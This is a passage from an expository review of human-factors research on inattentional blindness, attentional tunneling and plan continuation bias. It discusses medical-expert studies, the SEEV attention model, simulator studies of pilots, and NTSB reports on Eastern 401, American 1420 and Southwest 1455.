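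Thirty-three of 44 physicians (75 percent) caught the television line, and 10 of 46 (21.7 percent) caught the medical sentence. The paper's description of the method assigns the television line to Format A, but its table assigns it to Format B. The table is correct, because 46 physicians received Format A and 44 received Format B, and only the table's labels reproduce the percentages.

The gap suggests that a misplaced sentence is harder to notice when it sounds like its surroundings, but the way noticing was measured could also explain it. Kates and colleagues never asked the physicians whether they had seen anything odd. They counted people who underlined, circled or commented on the sentence, as one did by writing "ha, ha, ha" and drawing a smiley face. Because the medical sentence described normal pupils, a physician asked to list abnormalities could have read it, put it down to a copying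 mistake and written nothing. Kates and colleagues accept that some physicians may have noticed without saying so, which would affect the medical sentence more than the television line.

*Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017) avoided most of these problems. At a police academy in Illinois, trainees and experienced officers approached a parked car whose driver, played by an actor, had run a stop sign. A realistic but unloaded pistol lay on the dashboard in front of the passenger seat, in full view through the driver's window. Anyone who noticed a gun would have to act on it, and those who saw it always called attention to it, some by drawing their own training weapon.

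Fifty-eight of the 100 trainees missed the gun, as did 25 of the 75 officers. Simons questioned each person out of sight of the car, asking about weapons and drug paraphernalia, although there was no paraphernalia. Nobody claimed to have seen any, so it is unlikely that people claimed to have noticed the gun just to look good.

The actor was polite with about half the participants and hostile with the rest. Among the officers, 71 percent noticed the gun with the polite driver and 62 percent with the hostile one. Among the trainees, the figures were 45 and 39 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are not clear evidence that a driver's hostility distracts officers or makes them more alert to danger.

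### Does expertise protect?

Practice could plausibly make people either more or less likely to notice something unexpected. It makes a task easier, which might leave more attention for surprises. But with practice people also learn what to ignore, and the surprise may look like one of those things.

The police study supports the first argument, though the benefit of experience seems to level off early. Officers were clearly more likely than trainees to notice the gun. But among the officers, who averaged 12 years on patrol, years of experience hardly predicted noticing (a correlation of 0.08). Simons and Schlosser think trainees may have been occupied with what to say and where to stand, which officers no longer have to think about.

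An Australian experiment with fingerprint analysts supports the second. Forty professionals and 40 novices judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger, and one print in the last pair had a gorilla hidden in it. Half the participants saw a print with a small gorilla near the edge. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, so the groups did not really differ. The other half saw a print with a large gorilla that covered most of it and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Only two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices. Analysts learn to disregard differences in pressure, because the same finger leaves heavier and lighter prints. The analysts looked at the last pair for about twice as long as the novices did, and they were more accurate over the whole test, with 93 percent correct against 69.

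That result depends on what counts as noticing. The experimenters counted people as having noticed the gorilla even if they mentioned it only when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or a gorilla. When they counted only people who mentioned it while comparing the prints, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Everyone who reported the gorilla only when asked could describe it and say where it was, so the looser criterion seems reasonable, but the groups were small. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average. Age alone would not easily explain the result, because it should have had a similar effect with the small gorilla.

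Ekelund and colleagues pooled 14 samples from the studies available in April 2020. The samples compared people with more and less expertise at the main task, and included 1,153 people in total. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 62 percent of the novices missed the unexpected thing. The pooled odds ratio was 1.33 in the experts' favor, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28.

If 62 percent of novices miss something, an odds ratio of 1.33 means that about 55 percent of experts would miss it. The ends of the interval correspond to 42 and 68 percent, so experts might on average do much better than novices or slightly worse. The results also varied a great deal between studies. Ekelund and colleagues calculated that the true odds ratio in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76, which would put the experts' miss rate between 19 and 86 percent for the same novices.

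The researchers expected experts to do better when the surprise belonged to their own field, such as a gun for a police officer. The estimated advantage was instead larger for irrelevant surprises (odds ratio 2.10) than for relevant ones (1.13), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Corrections for unpublished studies lowered the overall odds ratio to 1.26 by one method and 1.06 by another.

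The meta-analysis may count some participants more than once. It includes 129 chiropractic students from a study in which they looked at X-rays containing gorillas, but Hults and colleagues list only 51 students. Ekelund and colleagues excluded students who had heard of the lung-scan gorilla, and counting 43 students three times, once for each gorilla they saw, gives exactly 129. If so, the real total for the meta-analysis would be nearer 1,070 people.

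The other detail, a discrepancy over one study, could change the conclusion. In that study, 40 nurses treated a simulated patient who was losing blood, and researchers recorded whether they noticed the warning signs. Ekelund and colleagues' meta-analysis counts 26 of the 40 as having noticed. The table in Hults and colleagues' review agrees, but the review's text lists 26 as having missed the signs. If the text is right, the meta-analysis has this sample reversed, and correcting it would change the sample from strongly favoring novices to strongly favoring experts. Repeating the meta-analysis with that correction gives an odds ratio of about 1.65, with an interval from about 1.0 to 2.7. The evidence that expertise offers some protection would then be borderline instead of absent. A sample of 40 people can change the result this much because there is so little evidence.

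Ekelund and colleagues suggest that the average effect is weak because expertise frees attention only when the task has become close to automatic. Radiologists who find 55 percent of the nodules are better than beginners, but they are still working hard. If this is right, experts should notice surprises more often than novices during tasks they can do almost without thinking. Nobody has tested that properly. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 1,000 people to detect an odds ratio of 1.33 reliably, and the typical sample in their analysis had 73.

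Later studies also found no clear link between experience and noticing. Among De Cassai's respondents, 7.2 percent of trainees noticed the gorilla, against 2.7 percent of anesthesiologists with 16 or more years of experience, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the study of written reports, senior physicians did somewhat better than residents, at 61 against 43 percent, but that difference could also be due to chance. Williams and colleagues found no link between noticing and either years of experience or the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week.

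Experts sometimes do worse than novices. In a study that Hults and colleagues review, medical students and qualified anesthesiologists watched a video of an operation and reported abnormalities. Eighty-three percent of the students noticed that the patient's head had moved, compared with 42 percent of the anesthesiologists. The students may have watched more of the scene because they had not yet learned which parts anesthesiologists usually watch.

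### Are these cases of inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues found 14 papers, published before October 2022, that claimed to study inattentional blindness in medicine. Four of these concern surgical displays that lay computer images over the patient's body, a problem closer to attention captured by a display. Hults and colleagues judged all 14 by three requirements:

- The object must be entirely unexpected, and if there are several, the researchers must report separately how many people noticed the first one they came across.
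- People must be able to do their main task without noticing the object.
- The researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking people or by recording an action that shows it beyond doubt.

All 14 papers have at least one fault. The best of the radiology studies is by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, whose only fault is that they did not report which of their three questions determined whether someone had noticed.

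The most common fault was using several surprises. This breaks the rule of one critical trial per person, since someone who spots a screw left in a patient will start looking for other stray objects. It also gives people more than one chance to notice something. If half of people would notice each object on its own, and the chances are independent, three-quarters would notice at least one of the two. In the chiropractic study, for example, students saw 20 X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla, each at a different strength. The researchers did not report which gorilla came first, so the miss rate for the first was either 90 or 80 percent. The students also had the questionnaire in hand throughout, and its last question was about the lung-scan gorilla, so anyone who read ahead had a strong hint.

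The table applies the same three requirements to the main studies described above. Hults and colleagues did not assess the last three.

| Study | Was the object unexpected? | Could people do the task without noticing it? | Was noticing measured directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew, Võ and Wolfe: gorilla in a lung scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the deciding question is unclear |
| Williams and colleagues: breast mass | Doubtful, since radiologists know that chest scans can show other disease, and there were two findings | Yes | Yes |
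| De Cassai and colleagues: gorilla in an X-ray | Yes | No, the survey asked for remarkable findings | Partly, from an open comment |
| Kates and colleagues: sentence in a report | Yes | Doubtful, since physicians had to list abnormalities | No |
| Simons and Schlosser: gun on a dashboard | Mostly, though police learn to look for weapons | Yes | Yes, from actions and questions |
| Fingerprint analysts: gorilla in a print | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the result depends on which answers count |

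A gorilla is a good test of inattentional blindness because nobody expects one, but it is a poor model of a medical mistake. Missing a breast mass is a more realistic mistake, though radiologists half expect to see one, which makes it a less clean test. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a 2019 review, radiologists learn to look for findings beyond the one they were asked about, and may have specific search strategies for doing so. Some of the radiologists who missed the breast mass may therefore have been dividing their attention between nodules and other findings, and searching badly for the other findings.

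Hults and colleagues think failures of divided attention may well be more common in medicine than inattentional blindness. The difference matters when a hospital chooses a remedy, because people can improve at dividing their attention, but there is little evidence that they can improve at noticing things they have no reason to look for.

De Cassai's survey illustrates why a result that fails the second requirement is no less worrying. The respondents were supposed to point out anything remarkable in each case. If they read the X-ray with that in mind and still overlooked a gorilla, they failed at their assigned task, which is arguably worse than missing something irrelevant to it.

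Nearly all of these studies, including the cleanest, may also be affected by the underreporting that Nartker and colleagues found in online volunteers. Apart from Simons and Schlosser, hardly anyone in this literature checked for false alarms, so nobody can say how many of the experts' misses were things they noticed but were too cautious to report.

### What researchers have repeated, and what they have only varied

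A direct replication repeats the original procedure with new people. A variation changes the object, the task or the observers, so a similar result extends the claim without checking the original figure. Almost all the studies of experts are variations. None of the 14 papers that Hults and colleagues found is a direct replication of the lung-scan experiment, and no direct replication seems to have come out since.

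The nearest thing is the first experiment by Williams and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers. They followed it in 2022 with a study of abdominal scans. They told some radiologists that the patients were kidney donors and others that they were liver donors, to focus each group on one organ. The radiologists searched that organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they detected 44 percent of the abnormalities. Each radiologist saw four abnormal cases and the paper reports only the total, so we can't tell how often they missed a first, truly unexpected abnormality.

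The most recent experiment with radiologists, by Lavender and Greer, appeared online in November 2024 and in a journal issue in January 2026. It tested whether a short checklist reduces inattentional blindness in 32 radiologists reading chest scans, so it is not a replication of the original study. *Stimulus over expertise*, an eye-tracking study from 2026, recorded where health students looked in clinical images, but not what they noticed or concluded. The students never looked at the critical part of the image on about 19 percent of trials. Where people look is a poor guide to what they see, because 12 radiologists looked straight at the gorilla and missed it.

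Different teams, using scans, written reports, a staged traffic stop and fingerprints, all found that a substantial share of trained people missed something in plain view, so it is unlikely that every result is a fluke. The size of the effect is less certain. The share of experts who missed the surprise ranges from 25 percent for one version of the misplaced sentence to 95 percent for the survey, and the studies differ in too many ways to say why.

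A direct replication of the lung-scan experiment with a few hundred radiologists would estimate the 83 percent miss rate more precisely and show whether radiologists really do better than novices. But it would be awkward to run because the gorilla is now famous. A new study might have to use an object that radiologists have not read about, which would make it another variation rather than a direct replication.

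## Attention captured by one display, fault or task

A pilot is tunneling when something else holds their attention and they fail to move it back to an instrument they know they should check, such as the altimeter. A radiologist who misses a gorilla in a lung scan is different, because they had no reason to look for one. Wickens, whose 2005 paper supplied the usual definition, reviewed four conditions that produce tunneling: flight data projected into the forward view, compelling three-dimensional displays, handling a fault, and complacency about automation. In December 1972, a crew over Florida was handling a fault while relying on an autopilot.

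### A burned-out light over the Everglades

Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 from New York with 176 people on board, was about to land at Miami at night when the green light that should have shown the nose wheel was down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west, and the captain had the first officer switch on the autopilot. The first officer removed the light's cover, but it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain divided his time between helping him and sending the second officer into a bay under the cockpit to check the wheel by eye. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help.

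The National Transportation Safety Board had data from two recorders, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) gives the last five minutes almost second by second.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 min 48 s | The aircraft drops 100 feet, and a correction stops the descent |
| 2 min 40 s | The first of several cuts in engine power, after which the aircraft starts to sink |
| 1 min 34 s | A half-second chime signals that the aircraft is 250 feet off its selected altitude, and nobody mentions it |
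| 32 s | A controller, whose radar shows 900 feet, asks how things are coming along |
| 28 s | The crew asks to turn back toward the airport |
| 7 s | The first officer remarks that they did something to the altitude |
| 5 s | The first officer asks whether they are still at 2,000 feet, and the captain asks what is happening |
| 2 s | A low-altitude warning starts to beep |

Ninety-nine people died, and two survivors died later of their injuries. Both bulbs in the landing-gear light had burned out.

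The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control column as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds was enough to release the autopilot's altitude hold while leaving the autopilot on. The only signs would have been a small light going out and a label disappearing from the instrument panels. The autopilot then no longer kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet, and the power cuts and slight nose-down control movements made it descend.

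The light did not hold all of the crew's attention. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots deliberately reduced power because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. If so, somebody checked the airspeed during the descent without checking the altitude. The crew was controlling speed by hand but thought the autopilot was controlling altitude, which would explain why they checked one and not the other.

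The captain of flight 401 reacted as soon as the first officer asked about the altitude, so he knew what the instruments meant. The controller's question had not had this effect. The crew could answer it by thinking about the landing gear, whereas the crew of flight 188 could answer the attendant's question about landing only by finding out where the aircraft was. The controller did not mention that his radar showed flight 401 at 900 feet, because the radar sometimes showed a wrong altitude for a moment and the crew's calm reply reassured him.

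Investigators considered two other explanations. The captain had a brain tumor that might have narrowed his side vision, but his family and fellow pilots had noticed no difficulty, and the NTSB ruled it out as a cause. The aircraft's two autopilots also had mismatched computers, and with one of them on, the first officer's panel could have wrongly shown that altitude hold was still working. The NTSB thought the crew was probably using the other autopilot but could not confirm it. Even if the panel was wrong, the altimeters would still have shown the aircraft's altitude, but nobody appears to have checked them until the last few seconds.

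### A model of where people look next

The SEEV model, which Wickens and others developed, predicts how people divide their gaze among several sources of information. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, a study for the US program to modernize air traffic control, describe the four parts as additive, with effort counting against a source:

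pull = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

Salience is how much the source stands out from its background. Effort grows with the distance the eyes have to travel. Expectancy is how often the source changes, and therefore how likely a look is to provide new information. Value is the priority of the task the source serves, multiplied by the source's relevance to that task. The lowercase letters are weights the modeler chooses. The altimeter on flight 401 had high value, but a crew that trusted the autopilot expected almost no new information from it.

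An extended version, N-SEEV, predicts whether people notice a sudden event. A simulated eye moves around the cockpit, making two looks a second. If it does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model records a miss.

Suppose a pilot is following a three-dimensional guidance display when a small amber warning light comes on at the far edge of the panel. The numbers here are invented. The weight on expectancy is 3 and the other weights are 1.

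| Source | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance display | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.1 + 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.6 |
| Warning light | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.2 |

The warning has the higher value but draws far less attention because it is dim, far away and unexpected. If the operator looks at each source in proportion to its pull, about 5 percent of looks (0.2 out of 3.8) go to the light. The chance that 15 looks in a row miss it is 0.947 to the power of 15, or 44 percent. Raising the light's salience to 0.6 would triple its pull and cut the miss rate to about 10 percent. Halving the rate of change on the guidance display would cut it only to about 30 percent.

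The real model covers many places to look and accounts for the event's distance from the current point of gaze, but it also has no separate term for absorption in a display. The modeler gives an engrossing display high numbers for expectancy and value, and has to justify those numbers. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, warn that this can be circular. If a display counts as compelling because pilots fail to look away from it, its compellingness cannot explain why they fail to look away.

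### What pilots miss in simulators

Wickens and colleagues also pooled simulator studies of off-nominal events, such as an aircraft on the runway, a radio tower in the flight path or a warning light on the panel. They found 34 suitable studies, of which 25 reported enough detail for the main comparisons. Pilots missed 32 percent of the events on average.

Researchers have focused on two kinds of display, the head-up display and the tunnel in the sky. The tunnel in the sky, which Wickens and colleagues call a highway in the sky, draws the planned route on the instrument panel as a three-dimensional path to steer along. Designers sometimes combine it with synthetic vision, a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead.

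| Display and type of event | Missed with the display | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel in the sky: first surprise, outside the window | 55% | 33% |
| Head-up display: events outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Head-up display: events inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| Head-up display: first surprise | 37% | 48% |
| Head-up display: later surprises | 40% | 28% |

The SEEV model would predict the tunnel result. Pilots look down into the cockpit more when a display there changes constantly and gives them most of their navigation information, so they look less often at the runway outside.

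Missed events with a head-up display are harder to explain this way, because the display keeps the pilot's eyes pointing out of the window. The early worry came from a 1980 simulator study by Fischer, Haines and Price, in which pilots with a head-up display were more likely to miss an aircraft moving onto the runway. That study had no statistical tests, but a meta-analysis in 2000 confirmed that pilots handled very rare events worse with the displays, although the displays helped with most tasks. Either the symbols clutter the view, or pilots can look through them at the runway while attending only to the symbols. In the second case, the pilots would be like the radiologists who looked directly at the gorilla and did not see it.

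The disadvantage of head-up displays did not appear for first surprises. Pilots with the display missed fewer of these events, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Several of the studies without a head-up display used a tunnel display instead, which may have raised the miss rate in the comparison group. It is therefore unclear from the pooled data whether head-up displays make pilots worse at noticing events they did not expect.

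Expectation strongly affected whether pilots noticed surprises outside the window. They missed 50 percent of the first surprises but only 23 percent of later ones, when they had already seen something go wrong. Tunnel displays probably explain some of this gap, since they were more common in the studies of first surprises. For surprises inside the cockpit, the miss rate was 41 percent in both cases, and Wickens and colleagues had no firm explanation.

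These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers added up events across studies, so a pilot who faced several events counts several times, and many comparisons are between studies with different pilots. The figures also differ between versions of the analysis. The conference paper, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues' *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009), counts 35 studies and gives a miss rate of 26 percent without the tunnel display, rather than 33. It also reports that pilots missed more events outside the window than inside the cockpit, but concludes the opposite. In the journal version, pilots missed 29 percent of events outside and 39 percent inside, which agrees with the conference paper's conclusion.

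Wickens and colleagues then checked N-SEEV against six of the pooled miss rates. Its predictions were all within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and the correlation between the two was 0.73. With only six rates, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. The researchers also set the model's numbers for each condition after the data were in, and they acknowledge that they tested it in hindsight. The model has done better at predicting where pilots look, accounting for more than 90 percent of the variation in three studies of light aircraft and 75 percent in a Boeing 747 simulator.

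The researchers then used the model to predict how often pilots in future cockpits would miss truly surprising events outside. The predicted miss rate was 52 percent for a pilot who has to watch a traffic display, and 83 percent for one who is also dealing with an engine failure. The researchers represented the engine failure by restricting the simulated eye's field of view, so the second figure assumes that a failure narrows attention. It estimates how many events pilots would miss if that happened, but it is not evidence that it does happen.

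### Surgeons with an augmented view

Four of the studies that Hults and colleagues reviewed tested whether surgeons miss things when a display draws anatomy over the camera image of the patient.

Dixon and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer a camera to a target inside a model of a head. The model contained a stray screw and an optic nerve bulging into the sinus, and nobody had told the participants about either. Participants who saw the outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the camera image steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either anomaly, compared with 12 of 17 who saw the ordinary image. If the outlines had no effect on noticing, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand.

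Using two anomalies makes this a less clean test of inattentional blindness, but there is little sign that noticing one led surgeons to search for the other. In the ordinary group, seven surgeons noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, but only two noticed both, slightly fewer than expected if the two were unrelated. Most surgeons in that group needed a specific question before they mentioned anything. Only four of all 32 surgeons answered yes when Dixon's team asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

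The other studies make it less likely that the overlay itself is to blame. In Dixon's second study, all 50 participants had the navigation information, either drawn over the picture or on a separate monitor. Eight of the 25 participants with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the monitor, and hardly anyone in either group noticed the nerve. This time the overlay did not improve steering. Marcus and colleagues then tested whether 50 medical students and junior doctors would notice a surgical clip. Nine of ten noticed it without guidance, compared with four of ten with guidance on a separate screen and between two and four of ten with three kinds of overlay. Guidance of any sort seemed to take attention away from the clip.

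When Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed 73 surgeons and trainees a video of an operation, about a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, with or without an overlay. The main task mattered much more. Only three of the 39 who were counting the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were just watching. The researchers suggest that the surgeons in Dixon's studies missed things because they were busy keeping the tracking equipment in view of its camera. If they are right, better equipment might remove the problem, but people watching a video may also behave differently from people holding the instruments.

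### Unheard alarms, stress and a failed engine

The altitude alert chime on flight 401 did not redirect the crew's attention, even though a sound can reach people wherever they are looking. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not hear it, but the recording shows only that it sounded and nobody commented. The captain and first officer were discussing the jammed cover when it sounded, and the second officer was probably in the bay below. They may have heard the chime without recognizing it as the altitude alert, or recognized it but lost track of it in the conversation.

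A New Zealand simulator study shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. For the master's thesis *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, Kinney (2018) recorded the eye movements and heart rates of 22 pilots, from students who had flown solo to commercial pilots, with 15 to 2,050 hours of experience. In one flight, a sudden change of wind shortly after takeoff caused a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the aircraft is flying too slowly. The stall horn sounded for 13 pilots. Five of them did not lower the nose and four pulled back the throttle, both errors, although everyone had responded correctly in a practice stall.

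Many pilots told Kinney afterwards that the event had confused them, which suggests that at least some heard the horn but did not connect it with a stall. Those pilots would have noticed the cue without understanding it. Kinney did not ask directly whether they had heard the horn.

Stress may be why people in trouble take in less. Kinney cites research from the 1950s onward in which people under stress made less use of cues at the edge of their attention. Her other emergency, an engine failure, could show whether pilots do the same. Each pilot had one engine failure announced on the briefing sheet and one without warning.

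Ten of the 22 pilots crashed or tried to land on water after the unexpected failure, while none crashed after the announced one. Their heart rates averaged 89 beats a minute in an uneventful flight, 94 in the announced failure and 98 in the unexpected one. They looked at the flight displays 6.5 percent of the time in the announced failure and 3.7 percent in the unexpected one. Time spent looking at the altimeter fell from 0.8 to 0.2 percent, and at the airspeed indicator from 1.9 to 0.8 percent.

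Kinney suggests that stress narrowed the pilots' attention, but she had predicted that surprised pilots would look at the displays for longer while they worked out what was wrong. When the stall was unexpected, they did look at the displays almost four times as long as when it was expected, and she took this as a search for information. Because her account fits both longer and shorter looking, it is difficult to test.

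The two engine failures also happened in different places. The unexpected one happened above a lake, where the pilots may have looked outside more because they had to search harder for somewhere to land. Kinney suggests that the difficulty of the landing might explain crashes in a companion experiment with students, and this explanation could apply equally to the pilots. Instructors also teach people to look outside when an engine fails.

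The signs of stress and narrowing did not predict who crashed. The pilots who crashed had slightly lower heart rates than those who landed safely (96 against 101) and spent about the same time on the displays (3.9 against 3.6 percent). Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were so small that a real link could have gone undetected. Dolan's (2020) press article, *Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan*, reports that the pilots who landed safely tended to look at the airspeed indicator, attitude indicator and altimeter for longer, but none of these differences was significant in the thesis. Dolan adds that Kinney and O'Hare also published the work in *Human Factors*.

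The best-supported finding is that the same pilots did worse without a warning. Airline pilots may be affected in the same way. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared stalls that airline pilots expected with stalls that surprised them. Kinney reports that a large share departed from the standard procedure when the stall was unexpected.

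### Whether a simulated surprise is a fair test

The 32 percent miss rate is the chance of missing an event once it has occurred. Wickens and colleagues point out that such events are very rare, so misses are rare too. If an aircraft blocked the runway on one landing in a million, and nobody else raised the alarm, pilots who missed a third of these aircraft would miss about one in every three million landings.

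The miss rate in simulator studies could be too high or too low as an estimate for real flights. Researchers choose events that are hard to see, because they learn nothing from an event that everybody notices. Pilots also have less to lose in a simulator and may look around less carefully than they would on a real flight. Both would make the rate too high. But volunteers in a simulator experiment know that something may go wrong, which would make it too low. In the pooled studies, pilots who had already had one surprise missed events outside the window half as often, and a pilot on an ordinary flight may not have had a surprise for years.

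In Kinney's study, the unexpected engine failure raised pilots' heart rates by 9 beats a minute over the uneventful flight. She compares this with a rise of roughly 10 to 15 beats in another study of pilots flying very difficult combat maneuvers. She concludes that a simulator can produce a physical reaction like being startled, without a loud noise or a distraction beforehand. But a similar rise in heart rate does not show that the pilots were equally afraid, or that they scanned their instruments as they would have in the air.

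Simulator results are hard to check against real flights because nobody can safely stage such events with real aircraft. Wickens and colleagues planned to include accident reports in their analysis, but gave up because pilots in nearly all the relevant accidents eventually noticed the problem, and the reports rarely showed how long that took. If noticing the problem eventually were enough, Flight 401 would count as a detection, because the first officer spoke up seven seconds before impact.

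## Continuing a flight or approach after conditions have changed

The crew of flight 401 did not know that the aircraft was descending, but two other airline crews knew much more about their situation. One could see a thunderstorm moving toward the airport, and the other could tell that its aircraft was too high and too fast, but both landed anyway and ran off the end of the runway. Berman and Dismukes used these accidents to illustrate plan continuation bias in their Flight Safety Foundation article.

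### A storm reported in pieces

American Airlines flight 1420, an MD-82 with 145 people on board, left Dallas/Fort Worth for Little Rock at 10:40 p.m. on June 1, 1999, more than two hours late. Fifteen minutes later, the airline's dispatcher wrote that thunderstorms might affect the arrival and suggested that the crew hurry to beat them. The aircraft had enough fuel to wait out the storm or divert to either of two other airports. The first officer said afterwards that he and the captain had not discussed delaying or diverting.

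The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Landing, American Airlines Flight 1420* (2001) gives the sequence of events below. A windshear alert warns that the wind changes sharply over a short distance.

| Time (p.m.) | What the crew saw or heard | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:25 | Lightning | The captain says they have to get there quickly |
| 11:34 | A storm northwest of the airport, wind 28 knots with gusts of 44 | The pilots discuss the crosswind limit for landing |
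| 11:39:12 | The airport, just visible | The first officer tells the controller the storm is farther off than he thought |
| 11:39:45 | First windshear alert | They ask to land from the other end of the runway, into the wind |
| 11:42 | A second part of the storm moving through, gusts of 34 knots | They agree on a short approach to save time |
| 11:44 | A cloud hiding the airport | They switch from a visual to an instrument approach |
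| 11:46:52 | Heavy rain at the airport, visibility under a mile | The captain says they are going right into it |
| 11:47:08 | Wind 30 knots with gusts of 45 | The first officer reads the wind back wrongly |
| 11:47:53 | Second windshear alert | The captain adds 20 knots to the approach speed |
| 11:48:12 | Visibility along the runway down to 1,600 feet | They continue |
| 11:49:12 | Gusts and turbulence | The captain calls it "a can of worms" |
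| 11:50:02 | The captain loses sight of the runway or its lights | He says he has it again three seconds later |
| 11:50:20 | Touchdown | |

The wind reports improved at one point. At 11:34 the crosswind on the runway the crew expected to use was about 24 knots, below the captain's stated limit of 30 knots for a dry runway but above the limit of 20 knots for a wet one. Five minutes later the reported wind had dropped to 11 knots, and the first officer remarked that it was a little better.

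At 11:47 a 30-knot wind was blowing from 350 degrees, at an angle of 50 degrees to the runway, which pointed to about 40 degrees. The crosswind was 23 knots, and 34 knots in gusts. The airline's limit was 15 knots in the visibility at that moment, and it fell to 10 knots a minute later as the visibility dropped. But the first officer had read the wind back as 45 knots from 30 degrees, almost straight down the runway, which would have meant a crosswind of only 8 knots. The controller did not correct him.

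The NTSB thinks the crew probably did not realize at this point that the wind was over the limit. It also accepts that during the descent they could reasonably have believed they would land before the storm arrived, and that some other crews would still have continued at 11:47:08. But it thinks they should have broken off the approach at the second windshear alert, which repeated the correct wind direction. They still had almost two and a half minutes to do so.

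The pilots came close to abandoning the approach. The first officer told investigators that he said "go around" at about 400 feet, but not in a strong voice, and that the captain was intent on flying. The pilots had also forgotten to arm the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings on landing and press the aircraft onto its wheels. The aircraft left the runway at about 97 knots and hit the approach light supports. The captain and ten passengers died.

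### Too high and too fast

Southwest Airlines flight 1455, a Boeing 737 with 142 people on board, approached Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000, in good visibility. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief* (2002), a controller had told the crew to keep at least 230 knots to fit between two other aircraft. He also turned the flight toward the runway about 8 nautical miles out, closer than usual. Twelve of 16 comparable flights on two other days joined the final approach between 9 and 15 miles out.

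The speed requirement ended automatically at 6:08:19 p.m., when the controller cleared the flight for its approach, but the crew did not extend the flaps or speed brakes for about another minute. The captain noticed a 20-knot tailwind on a cockpit display, but neither pilot mentioned it on the recording. They started the final descent only 3 miles from the runway, at 3,000 feet, so they had to descend at about 7 degrees instead of the normal 3.

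An automatic voice warned the crew throughout the last 35 seconds before touchdown, first with "sink rate" and then with "pull up". The captain said "that's all right". The 737 touched down at 182 knots, 44 knots above the target speed. Even with maximum braking, it needed about 4,700 feet to stop, and a metal fence stood about 4,150 feet ahead. The plane hit the fence at 32 knots and came to rest on a city street near a gas station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

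The airline's manual required a go-around if the speed and descent were wrong, and the captain knew this. He told investigators that he had been outside the company's limits at both 1,000 and 500 feet. He remembered only the "sink rate" warning and had not felt he needed to act on it. He said he had become "fixated on the runway" and could not explain why he had not gone around. The first officer heard both warnings and pointed at the airspeed indicator without speaking, because he believed the captain was correcting the problem. He told investigators that he thought the approach was stable, but also that it looked outside the limits, and these statements do not fit well together.

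When investigators asked him after the crash, the captain could state the rule, but he had not acted on it when it applied. He may have failed to recall it at the time. He may also have considered the rule and deliberately taken the risk of ignoring it, which would have given him a reason to say afterward that he couldn't explain himself.

### How often crews press on

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) counted 302 errors in 37 accidents. Of these, 232 were primary errors, and the rest were failures to catch or challenge them. The primary errors included 73 procedural errors and 51 tactical decision errors, such as ignoring a warning or a signal to change course. Tactical decision errors occurred in 25 accidents, but the category also includes other kinds of poor decisions, so the crew's own primary error was to continue with a failing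 plan in at most 25 accidents.

Berman and Dismukes found signs of plan continuation bias in at least nine of the 19 accidents in their NASA study. That is roughly half, but with so few accidents the true share could plausibly be from 24 to 71 percent. They also cite a Flight Safety Foundation task force that found "press-on-itis" in 42 percent of the accidents and incidents it reviewed.

Accident files leave out the crews that continued and landed safely, so none of these figures gives the chance that a crew will continue when it should stop. Dismukes (2009), in *Human Error or System Error*, reports an analysis of flight-recorder data from 16,000 airline approaches, in which 1 percent arrived too high or too fast and landed without ever becoming stable. That is about 160 landings broadly like the one at Burbank. The percentage does not show how many crews in the same position went around.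 Blajev and Curtis, in a 2017 report on go-around decisions, estimate that crews go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) compared the tracks of all arriving flights around Dallas/Fort Worth with weather radar on nine stormy days in 1997. Aircraft met storm cells 1,952 times, and the pilots flew through them 1,310 times (67 percent).

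Far from the airport, pilots nearly always went around intense storms and through weak ones, but close to it they mostly flew through storms of any strength. Within 25 kilometers of their destination, they flew through 266 of the 297 strong, very strong or intense storms they met (90 percent), compared with 157 of 611 (26 percent) farther out.

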